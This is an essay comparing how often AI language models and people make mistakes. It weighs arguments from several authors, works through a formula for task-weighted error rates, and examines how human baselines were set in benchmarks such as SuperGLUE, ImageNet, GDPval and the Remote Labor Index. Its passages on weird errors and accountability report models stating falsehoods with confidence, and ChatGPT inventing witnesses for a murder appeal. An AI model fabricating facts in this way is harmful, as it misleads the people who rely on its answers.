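On this view, human mistakes come at the edges of what someone knows. They cluster, so a person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and they increase with tiredness and distraction. The same person will also often answer "I don't know" to other calculus questions. A model's mistakes, on this view, come at seemingly random times and on any topic. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident when it is right and when it is absurdly wrong.

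The difference matters because institutions have built their safeguards around human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, who make errors if they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff write on the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments after it. Such safeguards work less well if no one can predict where or when an error will occur. Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more humanlike mistakes, and also building new safeguards. One example is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a person would soon lose patience with, and combine the answers.

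They overstate the contrast, and some of the evidence is in their own essay. They report that models tend to guess familiar place names when asked about more exotic locations, and that some lose track of facts in the middle of long documents. A supervisor could learn both patterns. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models invent birthdays also implies that errors will cluster, in this case on arbitrary facts. People can also be confident when they are wrong, as RT was about where she heard the news of the Challenger. Researchers have directly measured how far people and models make mistakes on the same items.

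Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related point that is less open to these objections. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she writes that people who have one skill often have similar ones, while models excel at some problems and fail on others that look much the same. Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

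Newer models may well count Oliver's kiwis correctly, and critics who rely on one famous failure tend to find their argument outdated within a year or so. Mitchell's general point doesn't depend on that example. Employers use exams and interviews because a person who does well on a sample of the work will probably do well on the rest. If that inference is weaker for models, then a model and a person with the same test score don't have the same expected errors at work.

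She also describes a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It had partly learned to detect rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions. Its error rate was accurate for those pictures, but a clinic that never photographs rulers couldn't expect the same rate. People also pick up false cues, but a dermatologist is unlikely to pick up that one.

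### Catastrophic errors and errors in easy cases

Cappelen and Dever consider two versions of the idea that machine errors are too strange, one of which they call "Off the Rails". Someone who says the capital of Missouri is St. Louis has made a small mistake, because St. Louis is a large, well-known city in the state and the actual capital, Jefferson City, is hard to remember. They then list worse and worse answers, including Omaha, Moscow, the Andromeda galaxy, "Grilled cheese sandwiches" and "Only on Tuesdays". At some point the listener concludes that the speaker never understood the question. The story of the man who walked across the English Channel seems to belong far down that list.

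Opponents of this view reply that people also make bizarre errors when they are stressed, on drugs or distracted. An explanation can also make a bizarre answer seem reasonable. "Only on Tuesdays" makes sense from someone who thought the question was about yoga class. The Channel question presupposed that someone had crossed on foot, so it had no correct direct answer, and a system strongly disposed to follow instructions might produce nonsense just to give one.

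The other version, "Bizarre Error", is about mistakes on easy tasks. Someone who adds 3477 and 2508 and gets 5975 instead of 5985 can still add, but someone who says that 1 and 1 make 3 perhaps can't. Models have failed to plan how to reverse a stack of two blocks, which looks like the second sort of mistake. Cappelen and Dever answer that people sometimes botch simple things for no reason, and that what is easy for people may not be easy for a model. The inside of a hollow mask looks to people like a face that bulges outward, because human vision evolved among mostly convex objects, but nobody concludes from this that people can't see. Two-block puzzles may trip up language models in a similar way.

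Comparing machine errors to human illusions is a fairly persuasive defense of machine minds, but it is a much weaker reason to rely on a machine, because a firm still has to pay for the damage after someone has explained the error. If ordinary office work often triggers such errors, as a hollow mask triggers an illusion in people, the charitable explanation is also a reason not to use the model.

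Explanations help when they let someone predict the next failure. ChatGPT gave a needlessly long solution to a river-crossing puzzle in which the boat could hold everything, but solved it sensibly when Cappelen and Dever told it to read carefully and not assume that the puzzle was a familiar one. A user who knows this can give the same instruction. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the point with a safecracker who fails on the first job. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, the gang can choose its banks accordingly. If nobody can find out why he failed, he may still be a genuine safecracker, but it's hard to plan a robbery around him.

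"Catastrophic" is also ambiguous. Cappelen and Dever use it for answers that are far from the truth, but people who rely on a model worry about answers that do a lot of damage. If a model is asked for the capital of Missouri, "St. Louis" is closer to the truth than "Grilled Cheese Sandwiches", but it could do more damage because someone might believe it and drive there to file papers with the state government.

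### The calculator objection

Another objection is that machines shouldn't be judged against human averages at all. Nobody would buy a calculator that got sums wrong as often as the average adult, and its maker couldn't defend it by saying that people make arithmetic mistakes too. On this view, human fallibility doesn't excuse a chatbot's errors either, because a chatbot is also a machine that people consult for answers. Marcus similarly says that the long-term goal of AI research is to build machines that reason reliably, not to recreate human failings.

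The reply is that the right standard depends on what the tool replaces. People expect calculators to be perfect because exact arithmetic is readily available. When someone asks a model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the alternative is a one-line program that counts letters without error, so the model should be held to that standard. When a law firm wants a summary of a long trial, no exact machine exists, and the alternative is a paralegal, who will miss things. A firm that insisted on perfection could end up rejecting a tool that missed less than the paralegal. For someone who would otherwise have no help, the model should be compared with guessing.

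This answers the objection as far as error rates go, but calculators have also taught people not to check answers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may be hallucinating less but still give wrong answers in polished, very confident language, and that people might stop checking facts altogether once the tools are right often enough. Such errors are harder to notice than a claim that cabbages eat goats, which any reader would catch. A tool that makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces can still let more through if people checked the person's work but don't check the tool's.

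### Who answers for a mistake

When an accountant gets a tax return wrong, the client can ask for an explanation, complain to a professional body and expect the accountant to be more careful next year. A model can also give an explanation, but Schneier and Sanders warn that it may be plausible and wrong. People give such explanations too, as the shoppers who praised identical stockings showed. The bigger differences between people and models are in how their errors are punished and corrected.

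Cappelen and Dever discuss an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that models can't make assertions. According to the argument, a speaker can assert something only if they are open to sanctions for doing it badly, and a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it. Models have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them. Cappelen and Dever point out that one could accept that models can't be sanctioned and still deny that assertion requires being open to sanctions. But even if a model can assert things, it has no license to lose, whereas an accountant does and so has a reason to check the figures again before signing.

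Chatbots apologize when users point out errors, but *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes them as indifferent to whether the apology succeeds as an apology, just as Hicks and colleagues describe them as indifferent to truth. A good apology from an employee usually comes with some prospect of change, whereas a user's correction of a chatbot may not outlast the conversation. However, a developer can fix a fault for every user at once, while no professional body can correct all its members at once.

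People can still be held accountable for a model's mistakes. Hicks and colleagues worry in Scientific American that treating chatbots as agents may shift blame away from their users and programmers, but when ChatGPT invented witnesses for a murder appeal in New Mexico, the court fined the lawyer. A lawyer who uses a model is as accountable as one who doesn't. It is harder to say who is accountable when a model acts without anyone reading its work. Axios notes that enthusiasts still promise "a human in the loop", but that with autonomous agents it is becoming unclear what the loop is.

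### Claims open to test

Evidence can settle much of this. To test Schneier and Sanders's claim, researchers could give people and models the same questions, sort the questions by topic, and measure what share of each group's errors falls in the worst tenth of topics and how many errors came with an expression of doubt. If Mitchell is right, scores on one task should predict scores on a similar task better among people than among models. To test Marcus's claim, researchers could count the false answers that remain after a model has searched and reconsidered. Employers could test whether sanctions deter errors by comparing people's error rates with and without a penalty.

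No amount of data would settle some other disagreements. Hicks and Routledge could agree on every measurement of how closely a model's answers track the truth and still disagree about whether to call them bullshit. Data can settle only part of a disagreement about severity, since an insurer can count the large overpayments but still has to decide how much worse they are than small ones.

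## The view that reliability can only be compared task by task

According to a third view, neither models nor people have an overall error rate until someone has picked the tasks and decided how much each one counts, and a different choice can change which side has the lower rate. Amodei assumes that overall rates exist when he suspects that models in general hallucinate less than people, and Schneier and Sanders assume the same when they claim that machine errors stand out for their weirdness rather than their frequency. The insurance firm in the earlier example didn't have to make this choice because it had only one kind of work to assign.

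This view starts from Cappelen and Dever's remark that an eight-year-old has no single success rate at planning, since a tester can raise or lower the rate by choosing the tasks. They also imagine aliens with perfect recall and poor social skills, who decide that humans have no minds because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. The aliens have measured human memory correctly, but they wrongly treat the task they happen to be good at as the one that counts.

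### The generality problem

Philosophers encountered a version of this difficulty in 1979, when Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as seeing or inferring. But every belief comes from many types of process at once. In an example from PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, someone believes that they are looking at a computer. The belief comes from visual perception, from visual perception under favorable conditions, and from visual perception under favorable conditions at that very place and time. According to PhilArchive, the belief is moderately justified under the broadest description, highly justified under the next, and impeccably justified under the narrowest, which covers a single belief that happens to be true.

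This is called the generality problem, and Goldman noticed it himself. Conee and Feldman used it to argue against reliabilists in a 1998 paper. They borrow William Alston's definition, which counts a type of process as reliable if it would produce mostly truths across a wide range of the situations people typically encounter. The definition explains what makes a type reliable, but not how to determine which type a particular belief belongs to. Conee and Feldman insist that a solution must be principled, since anyone can pick types case by case until the results match their intuitions. Philosophers have proposed many solutions, but none has won general acceptance.

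"Asking a model" has the same problem. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord has to give her. She is asking a language model, and more specifically a particular model with web search on, about one state's housing law, late in a conversation where two states have already been mixed up. With invented figures, the error rate might be 15% for language models of all sizes, 3% for this model with search, and 30% for this model in muddled conversations. If the description covers only her question and the one answer she got, the rate is either 0% or 100%. "Asking a person" can likewise mean asking a passer-by, a lawyer, a housing lawyer, or a housing lawyer at the end of a long day.

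The tenant is in a better position than the reliabilist, though. A reliabilist needs a rule for which beliefs are justified, whoever is asking. The tenant only has to decide whether to trust answers to questions like hers, so she can describe the process by what she knows beforehand, such as the model, its tools and the subject. She should want a description that fits her case closely, but the closer the fit, the less data she is likely to have. If researchers have checked 20 answers of her kind and found one error, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 25%.

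Someone who wants to know whether models in general are more reliable than people in general has no particular question in mind, so nothing about their situation determines which description to use.

### How the weights change the result

Alston's phrase about situations that people typically encounter already contains a weighting, because people encounter some situations more often than others. The weights can be written out. For a system s, which may be a person or a model, the cross-task error rate is:

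E(s) = sum over tasks t of w(t) × e(s,t)

Here w(t) is task t's share of the use, so the weights add up to 1, and e(s,t) is the share of attempts at task t that s gets wrong. If some errors cost more than others, the expected cost per job is:

L(s) = sum over tasks t of w(t) × c(t) × e(s,t)

where c(t) is the cost of one error on task t.

In a hypothetical office that handles routine drafts and obscure lookups, a person makes errors on 4% of the drafts and 20% of the lookups, while a model makes errors on 6% and 10%, respectively.

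| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on routine drafts | 4% | 6% |
| Error rate on obscure lookups | 20% | 10% |
| Average with equal weights | 12% | 8% |
| Average with 90% drafts, 10% lookups | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Cost per 100 jobs with the 90–10 mix, if a lookup error costs ten times as much | 23.6 | 15.4 |

With equal weights, the model makes a third fewer errors. If nine jobs in ten are drafts, the person does better, with an error rate of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6% against the model's 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 10% = 6.4%. The last row keeps this mix of jobs but counts each lookup error as ten draft errors. In 100 jobs the person makes 3.6 draft errors and 2 lookup errors, for a weighted total of 3.6 + 20 = 23.6. The model makes 5.4 draft errors and 1 lookup error, for a total of 5.4 + 10 = 15.4, so it does better under this weighting.

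Neither the person's nor the model's error rate on either task changes from row to row. Only the mix of drafts and lookups and the cost of mistakes change. The model makes fewer errors overall whenever lookups are more than one job in six. With the 90–10 mix, its errors cost less in total whenever a lookup error costs more than 1.8 times as much as a draft error.

The same arithmetic limits the third view. If the model made errors on only 3% of drafts, it would be better at both tasks, and no weighting of the tasks or their errors could put the person ahead as long as both faced the same mix of work. The weights can change which side comes out ahead only when each side is better at some task. If models come to beat people at every part of a job, the weights will affect only the size of the gap.

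A defender of overall rates can also point out that the error rate on a single task, e(s,t), is itself an average. The office's "routine drafts" may include letters with and without figures, and the model may be worse than the person only at those with figures. If averaging over different tasks is illegitimate, so is averaging within a task, and dividing tasks further eventually leaves single answers that are either right or wrong. So the claim that reliability can be compared "only task by task" can't be quite right. A more modest version is that an average is useful to someone to the extent that the mix of work behind it resembles their own, and that the mix behind overall rates for "people" and "models" resembles almost nobody's.

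### Common scales for people and models

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to depend less on the choice of tasks by measuring the abilities that tasks require. They want a statement such as "this model is at level 3 in reasoning" to mean the same thing whichever test it came from, and to refer to a known share of the world's population.

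They begin with questions that people have already answered. These come from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the public-domain reasoning tests known as ICAR, a two-minute reasoning test taken by volunteers in the UK Biobank health study, and a set of 401 questions for testing language models. A language model then rates how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a question might require a lot of quantitative reasoning but very little attention.

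Next, the researchers estimate how many people in the world could answer each question. They give a language model the question, a description of the people who took the test and the share who got it right, and ask it to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and language. If p is the estimated share of humanity that would succeed, the difficulty level is:

L = −log_B(p)

Each step up the scale divides the share of people who succeed by the base B. With a base of 10, one person in ten could answer a question at level 1, and one in a thousand could answer a question at level 3.

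The original version of these scales used a base of 10 for every ability. Romero and colleagues found that no single base fits them all. They estimated a base of about 32 for volume (how much material a question involves), 17 for attention, 5.1 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. With these bases, about one person in 33,000 would succeed at level 3 in volume, compared with about one in 130 at level 3 in knowledge, while higher levels of comprehension hardly reduce the number of people who succeed. A model's raw levels in different abilities were therefore in different units and could not be compared directly. After the correction, current AI ranks higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in the other abilities.

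To check the estimates, the researchers gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, the more varied test, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so they ranked the TIMSS questions more accurately than the language models did.

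That is a serious weakness, because generalizing from test takers to all of humanity is a much bigger step, and nobody has checked it by giving these questions to a random sample of the world's population. The choice of human participants is also a problem for ordinary comparisons. The scales would still be useful if the estimates improved. Someone could rate the demands of a new task and predict how well people and models would do it without testing either, which would provide estimates of e(s,t) for tasks that nobody has studied.

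But the result would still be a profile with 18 entries, and somebody would have to weight them to get an overall winner. The scales also measure how rare an ability is, not how often a person who has it makes mistakes. Nearly every clerk can copy an invoice number, so that task ranks at the bottom of the scale, but clerks still copy some numbers wrong.

### Testing people and models together

In the invented office, the error rate is lowest when the person writes the drafts and the model does the lookups. It is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6%, lower than either would achieve alone. The task-by-task rates show that the work should be split this way, whereas comparing overall rates would only show which of the two should do all of it.

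Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that researchers should test people and models working together on the same task. They think contests between a model alone and a person alone encourage developers to build replacements for workers, and they would rather ask how much more a person can achieve with a model's help. Their concern about jobs and wages is separate from reliability, but their proposal matters for comparing error rates because a team's error rate can't be worked out from the separate rates of its members.

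Suppose the model writes the drafts, 6% of which contain errors, and the person checks them. If the person catches half of the errors and adds none, 3% of the drafts go out wrong, which is better than the person's own 4%. If the person catches only a quarter, 4.5% go out wrong, and the office would have done better without the model. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which a model that was more accurate on its own could make the team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the more complex model would be wrong.

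How people use a model also changes the outcome. Chen and Chan, whose study Kulveit and colleagues describe, compared a model that wrote creative content with one that gave feedback on what people had written. Feedback brought non-experts closer to the quality of experts. Having the model write the content made the experts' work worse, because they stuck too closely to what it had produced. Woelfle and colleagues found that people and models appraising medical evidence together were 89% to 96% accurate on systematic reviews, better than either did separately.

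Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the quality and speed of the team's work, whether people rely on the model to the right degree, what they learn, and how well the team recovers from mistakes. They accept that such tests are slow and expensive, so they suggest keeping cheap tests of models alone for basic screening, using simulated people for early trials of a team, and saving real participants for systems close to release. Simulated people are currently a poor guide to error rates because they tend not to show tiredness and bias, which are among the main reasons real people miss things.

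They also want to keep testing models on their own. A self-driving car has to be safe by itself, and when nobody will check a model's work, a team's score would be the wrong measure.

Testing teams still requires a choice of tasks, because a team has an error rate only on some set of tasks. The rate also depends on who the person in the team is, so the generality problem is, if anything, worse for teams.

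### The Remote Labor Index

The best-known attempts to cover many kinds of work don't report error rates. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects from start to finish. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 464* that the projects include architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

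Paid professionals have already completed each project. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a record of 15.8%, set by Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at its high effort setting, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 17.9%.

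Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* says the index was created because most research benchmarks test isolated skills and so reveal little about real automation. An error rate has the same limitation. If one of the 40 measurements on a floor plan is wrong, the error rate is 2.5%, but the client may be unable to use the plan, in which case the index counts the project as failed. The index also covers missing files and ugly or half-finished work, which a count of false statements would leave out.

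In exchange, it leaves out information that an error rate would provide. A video with clumsy titles and a building plan with a dangerous mistake can each count as one failure. It also doesn't show how many false statements the agents made, or whether they reported that they were stuck.

The index has no failure rate for people either, because the professional's work is the standard. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first, so a person wouldn't score 100%. If the two were equally good, each would match or beat the other on at least half of the projects, and on more than half if there were many ties. The best agent's 41.3% is below that level, but the size of the gap is unknown because the index has no human score.

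### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, comes closer to comparing workers. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and a typical one takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a person and said which they preferred.

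When the benchmark came out, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives the latest rates of wins or ties against human experts as 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 lost the other 15.1% of its comparisons, so unless about 70% or more were ties, graders preferred its work to the experts' more often than the reverse.

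A grader's preference reflects everything a client would notice, including layout, structure and whether the work followed the brief, so a handsome report with one wrong figure may beat a plain one with none. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons and found factual errors mentioned in only 2% to 3% of the work by the four models they analyzed. GPT-5 left out required content more often (5.4%) than it got facts wrong (2.2%). These figures exclude any error that a grader didn't mention, and there are no equivalent figures for the human experts, so GDPval can't show whether the models or the experts made more mistakes.

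It does give some information about severity, unlike a plain error rate. Other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost and most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the person's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like a mistaken diagnosis.

Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated what using a model would cost if an expert reviewed its work and redid the task whenever the work wasn't good enough:

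expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of reviewing its work, H the cost of an expert doing the task, and w the model's win rate (not the weight in the earlier formulas). On average, H was $361 and R was $86. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and cost less than a dollar to run, so using it would have cost about $307 per task, $54 less than having an expert do the task alone. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have cost more than the expert alone.

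As they acknowledge, this leaves out catastrophic mistakes. L(s) shows that the whole saving would be gone if using the model added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that got past the reviewer and cost $54,000.

Performance also varied widely around the averages. In the original tests, the strongest models came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors. Win rates were highest on tasks that took less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length and left it to work out the rest, as new employees often have to. Those models are now old, and the gaps may have closed, but at the time the average would have badly misled an office manager.

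GDPval's newer scores no longer compare models with people. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) replaced the win rate against experts in its results table with GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA compares models with each other and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by giving another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600, so these ratings can't be compared with a person's.

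Two tests that claim to cover a wide range of paid work provide a real case of the reversal in the invented office. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completes nearly twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. On GDPval-AA, Opus 5.5 is level with Fable 5.2 or slightly ahead (the margins of error overlap). The tests used different settings, which may explain some of the difference. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a similar split between two earlier models. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by over 100 points on the previous version of GDPval-AA, but knew fewer facts. If broad tests can rank the same two models differently, an average that puts models ahead of people, or behind them, should be reported with its list of tasks.

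### Taking the weights from actual use

People who want an overall rate can reasonably reply that the weights don't have to be arbitrary, because w(t) can come from what people actually do. A consumer price index averages the prices of bread, rent and bus fares, using weights from what households spend. No household buys exactly that basket, but the index is still a useful measure of inflation. A government deciding how to regulate chatbots, or an insurer covering thousands of firms that use them, needs such an average.

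GDPval uses data about real work to select occupations, but its published score doesn't weight each task by how often people do it. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations by the total wages they pay, and used the US Labor Department's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is only to decide which occupations are mainly digital. GDPval also leaves out manual work and work that depends on talking to other people, so even a perfectly weighted score would cover only part of most jobs.

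Records of how people use chatbots are another possible source of weights. Anthropic publishes an index of what its users do with Claude, and Kulveit and colleagues cite its estimate that 52% of tasks now involve the model assisting a person, up from 47% in 2025. They also point out that users choose tasks that suit the model. Weights taken from chatbot use would therefore favor models. Weights taken from existing jobs might favor people in the same way, since employers have long shaped jobs around what people can do. In the invented office, questions put to the chatbot might be mostly lookups, while the staff's timesheets are mostly drafts, so the chatbot log would favor the model and the timesheets would favor the staff.

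So actual use narrows the choice of weights but doesn't settle it. Someone still has to decide whose use counts. Conee and Feldman's demand for a principled rule applies here too, since a person who picks the weights after seeing the error rates can usually get the answer they wanted. The honest approach is to fix the weights first, then publish the error rates for each task and the mix of tasks at which the result would change. If the model is better once lookups exceed one job in six, for example, a firm can count its own lookups to see whether the model is better for its work.

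## Who the humans are and how they were tested

Even after the tasks and their weights are fixed, the human error rate on each task depends on who takes the test. Suppose a model gets 10% of the questions in a tax quiz wrong. Average adults might get 40% wrong, paid online workers 25%, typical accountants 12% and the best accountant 6%. The model then does better than a typical accountant but worse than the best one. It also does much worse than a panel of five typical accountants who vote on every question, because the majority is wrong only about 1.4% of the time if their mistakes are independent. If they all get the same questions wrong, the panel's error rate is still 12%. A paper could report any of these human error rates as "human performance".

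Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises anyone who reads that AI has outperformed people to check how well the people did. His example is a study by Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer medical questions and put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. Doctors probably take less care when replying to strangers on Reddit than when seeing patients, so the result is weak evidence of how well they answer questions in their clinics. The comparison is still the right one for someone who would otherwise have asked Reddit.

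### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

SuperGLUE is a set of ten tests of English comprehension that researchers once used to rank language models. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where its human scores came from. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) The best machine scores at the time, which came from specialized systems, were higher than the human scores on six of the ten tests. ChatGPT, then only a few months old, did worse than people on all five tests for which the paper gives its score. The machine scores are now out of date, but the problems with the human scores could recur in any new test.

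| Task | Best machine score (out of 100) | Human score | Items people answered | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 92.4 | 89.0 | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 |
| CB (whether a text implies a claim) | 98.6 | 95.8 | 100 of 250 | $23.75 |
| MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences) | 89.6 | 81.8 | all 166 | unknown |
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 96.4 | 91.7 | all 10,000 | $3.60 |
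| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 96.0 | 93.6 | 500 of 3,000 | $17 |
| AX-g (working out whom a pronoun refers to) | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100 of 356 | $23.75 |

The language models answered every item, but people answered only 3% of the items on BoolQ. They got 89 out of 100 right, so the true human score could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 94%, and the models' lead on that task may have been due to chance.

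The human scores also measured different things. On RTE, five people answered each question and the majority's answer counted, so the 93.6% is the accuracy of a group vote. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score is an average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. People kept a narrow lead there, 80.0 to 77.7, and it might have been wider if they had voted. On six of the tasks, SuperGLUE admitted only workers who did at least as well as the median worker in a practice round.

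In the first version of SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles, the researchers used one worker's answer to each question as the human answer and marked it against the other workers' answers. Two people who highlighted slightly different phrases could therefore count as disagreeing, and Declerck and colleagues think the method probably underestimated how well people did. The researchers also told the workers to answer five questions in two minutes and paid them $9 an hour, or 6 cents a question. The best systems scored 8.3 points higher than the workers.

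Declerck and colleagues conclude that such results aren't real evidence of superhuman ability. They add that the results don't show that people are better either, since nobody had run the fairer test.

### Two human error rates for the same recordings

A few years earlier, two companies had measured people's error rates on the same telephone calls and got different results. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) compared Microsoft's speech recognition with professional transcribers. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers included the test calls without mentioning it. One transcriber typed each call and a second corrected it.

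Microsoft researchers compared their speech recognition system with human transcribers by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in a reference transcript. The transcribers' rate was 5.9% on Switchboard, a set of calls between strangers with an assigned topic, and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. The system's rates were 5.8% and 11.0%, and the researchers announced that it had reached human parity.

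Researchers at IBM thought the human error rates looked high, because an older, widely quoted figure was 4%. (Xiong and colleagues had traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no data behind it.) Saon, Kurata and colleagues therefore had a transcription company repeat the transcription more carefully for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). The company chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked their transcripts.

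| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, before checking | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| IBM's best transcriber, before checking | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

On Switchboard, Microsoft's system did better than one of IBM's unchecked transcribers and worse than the other two. On CallHome, it did worse than all three. IBM's own system, with error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, also did worse than the best transcriber on both. Saon and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two human rates on CallHome mainly to Microsoft's transcribers leaving out words far more often.

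Stolcke and Droppo (2017), who had both worked on the Microsoft project, suggest a reason why IBM's transcribers made fewer errors than Microsoft's in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. IBM's transcribers could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's heard short segments from one speaker at a time. The software got the same segments, so the conditions were equal, but people lost context they normally use to work out unclear words. Stolcke and Droppo also point out that IBM reported the transcriber with the lowest error rate on the test itself, which slightly understates the human error rate. They ask how much human effort researchers should allow, since IBM could have hired more transcribers or let them confer.

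Which people to compare software with depends on what the transcript is for. A company that buys routine transcripts should compare it with the routine service, while a court that wants the most accurate record available should compare it with IBM's best transcriber. People also wrote the reference transcripts, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out, so part of each "human error rate" is disagreement between people.

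### Two people and a thousand categories

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that programs try to sort into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compares GoogLeNet, the winner of that year's contest, with two people who had first learned to recognize many of the categories. By the contest's rules, the first person got 5.1% of 1,500 images wrong, and GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The second person got 12.0% of 258 images wrong, and GoogLeNet got 5.8% of those wrong. When the 5.1% is quoted alone as the human error rate, it describes only one well-prepared person.

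An average adult has no comparable score, because the test is close to impossible without preparation. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* concludes that people need a lot of training to compete. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) used untrained people to label 10,000 of the images. The researchers considered choosing from all 1,000 categories infeasible, so they first cut the list to a few plausible labels for each image. That is a sensible way to get labels, but it makes the task much easier, so an error rate from the short list wouldn't be comparable to one from the original contest.

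Some of the answers counted as human mistakes may also have been correct. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that Shankar and colleagues relabeled 20,000 ImageNet pictures, and that about a fifth had more than one valid label.

### Doctors without their references

Experts can also do badly because a test takes away their usual tools. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive puzzles. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model with the case file supplies only the findings requested.

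Nori and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians worked on the 56 most recent cases and got 19.9% of them right on average, which is an error rate of about 80%. The best got 41% right. OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% right on the full set of 304 cases. Microsoft's own system, which had o3 play five doctors with different roles, reached 85.5% in its most accurate setting. (The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.)

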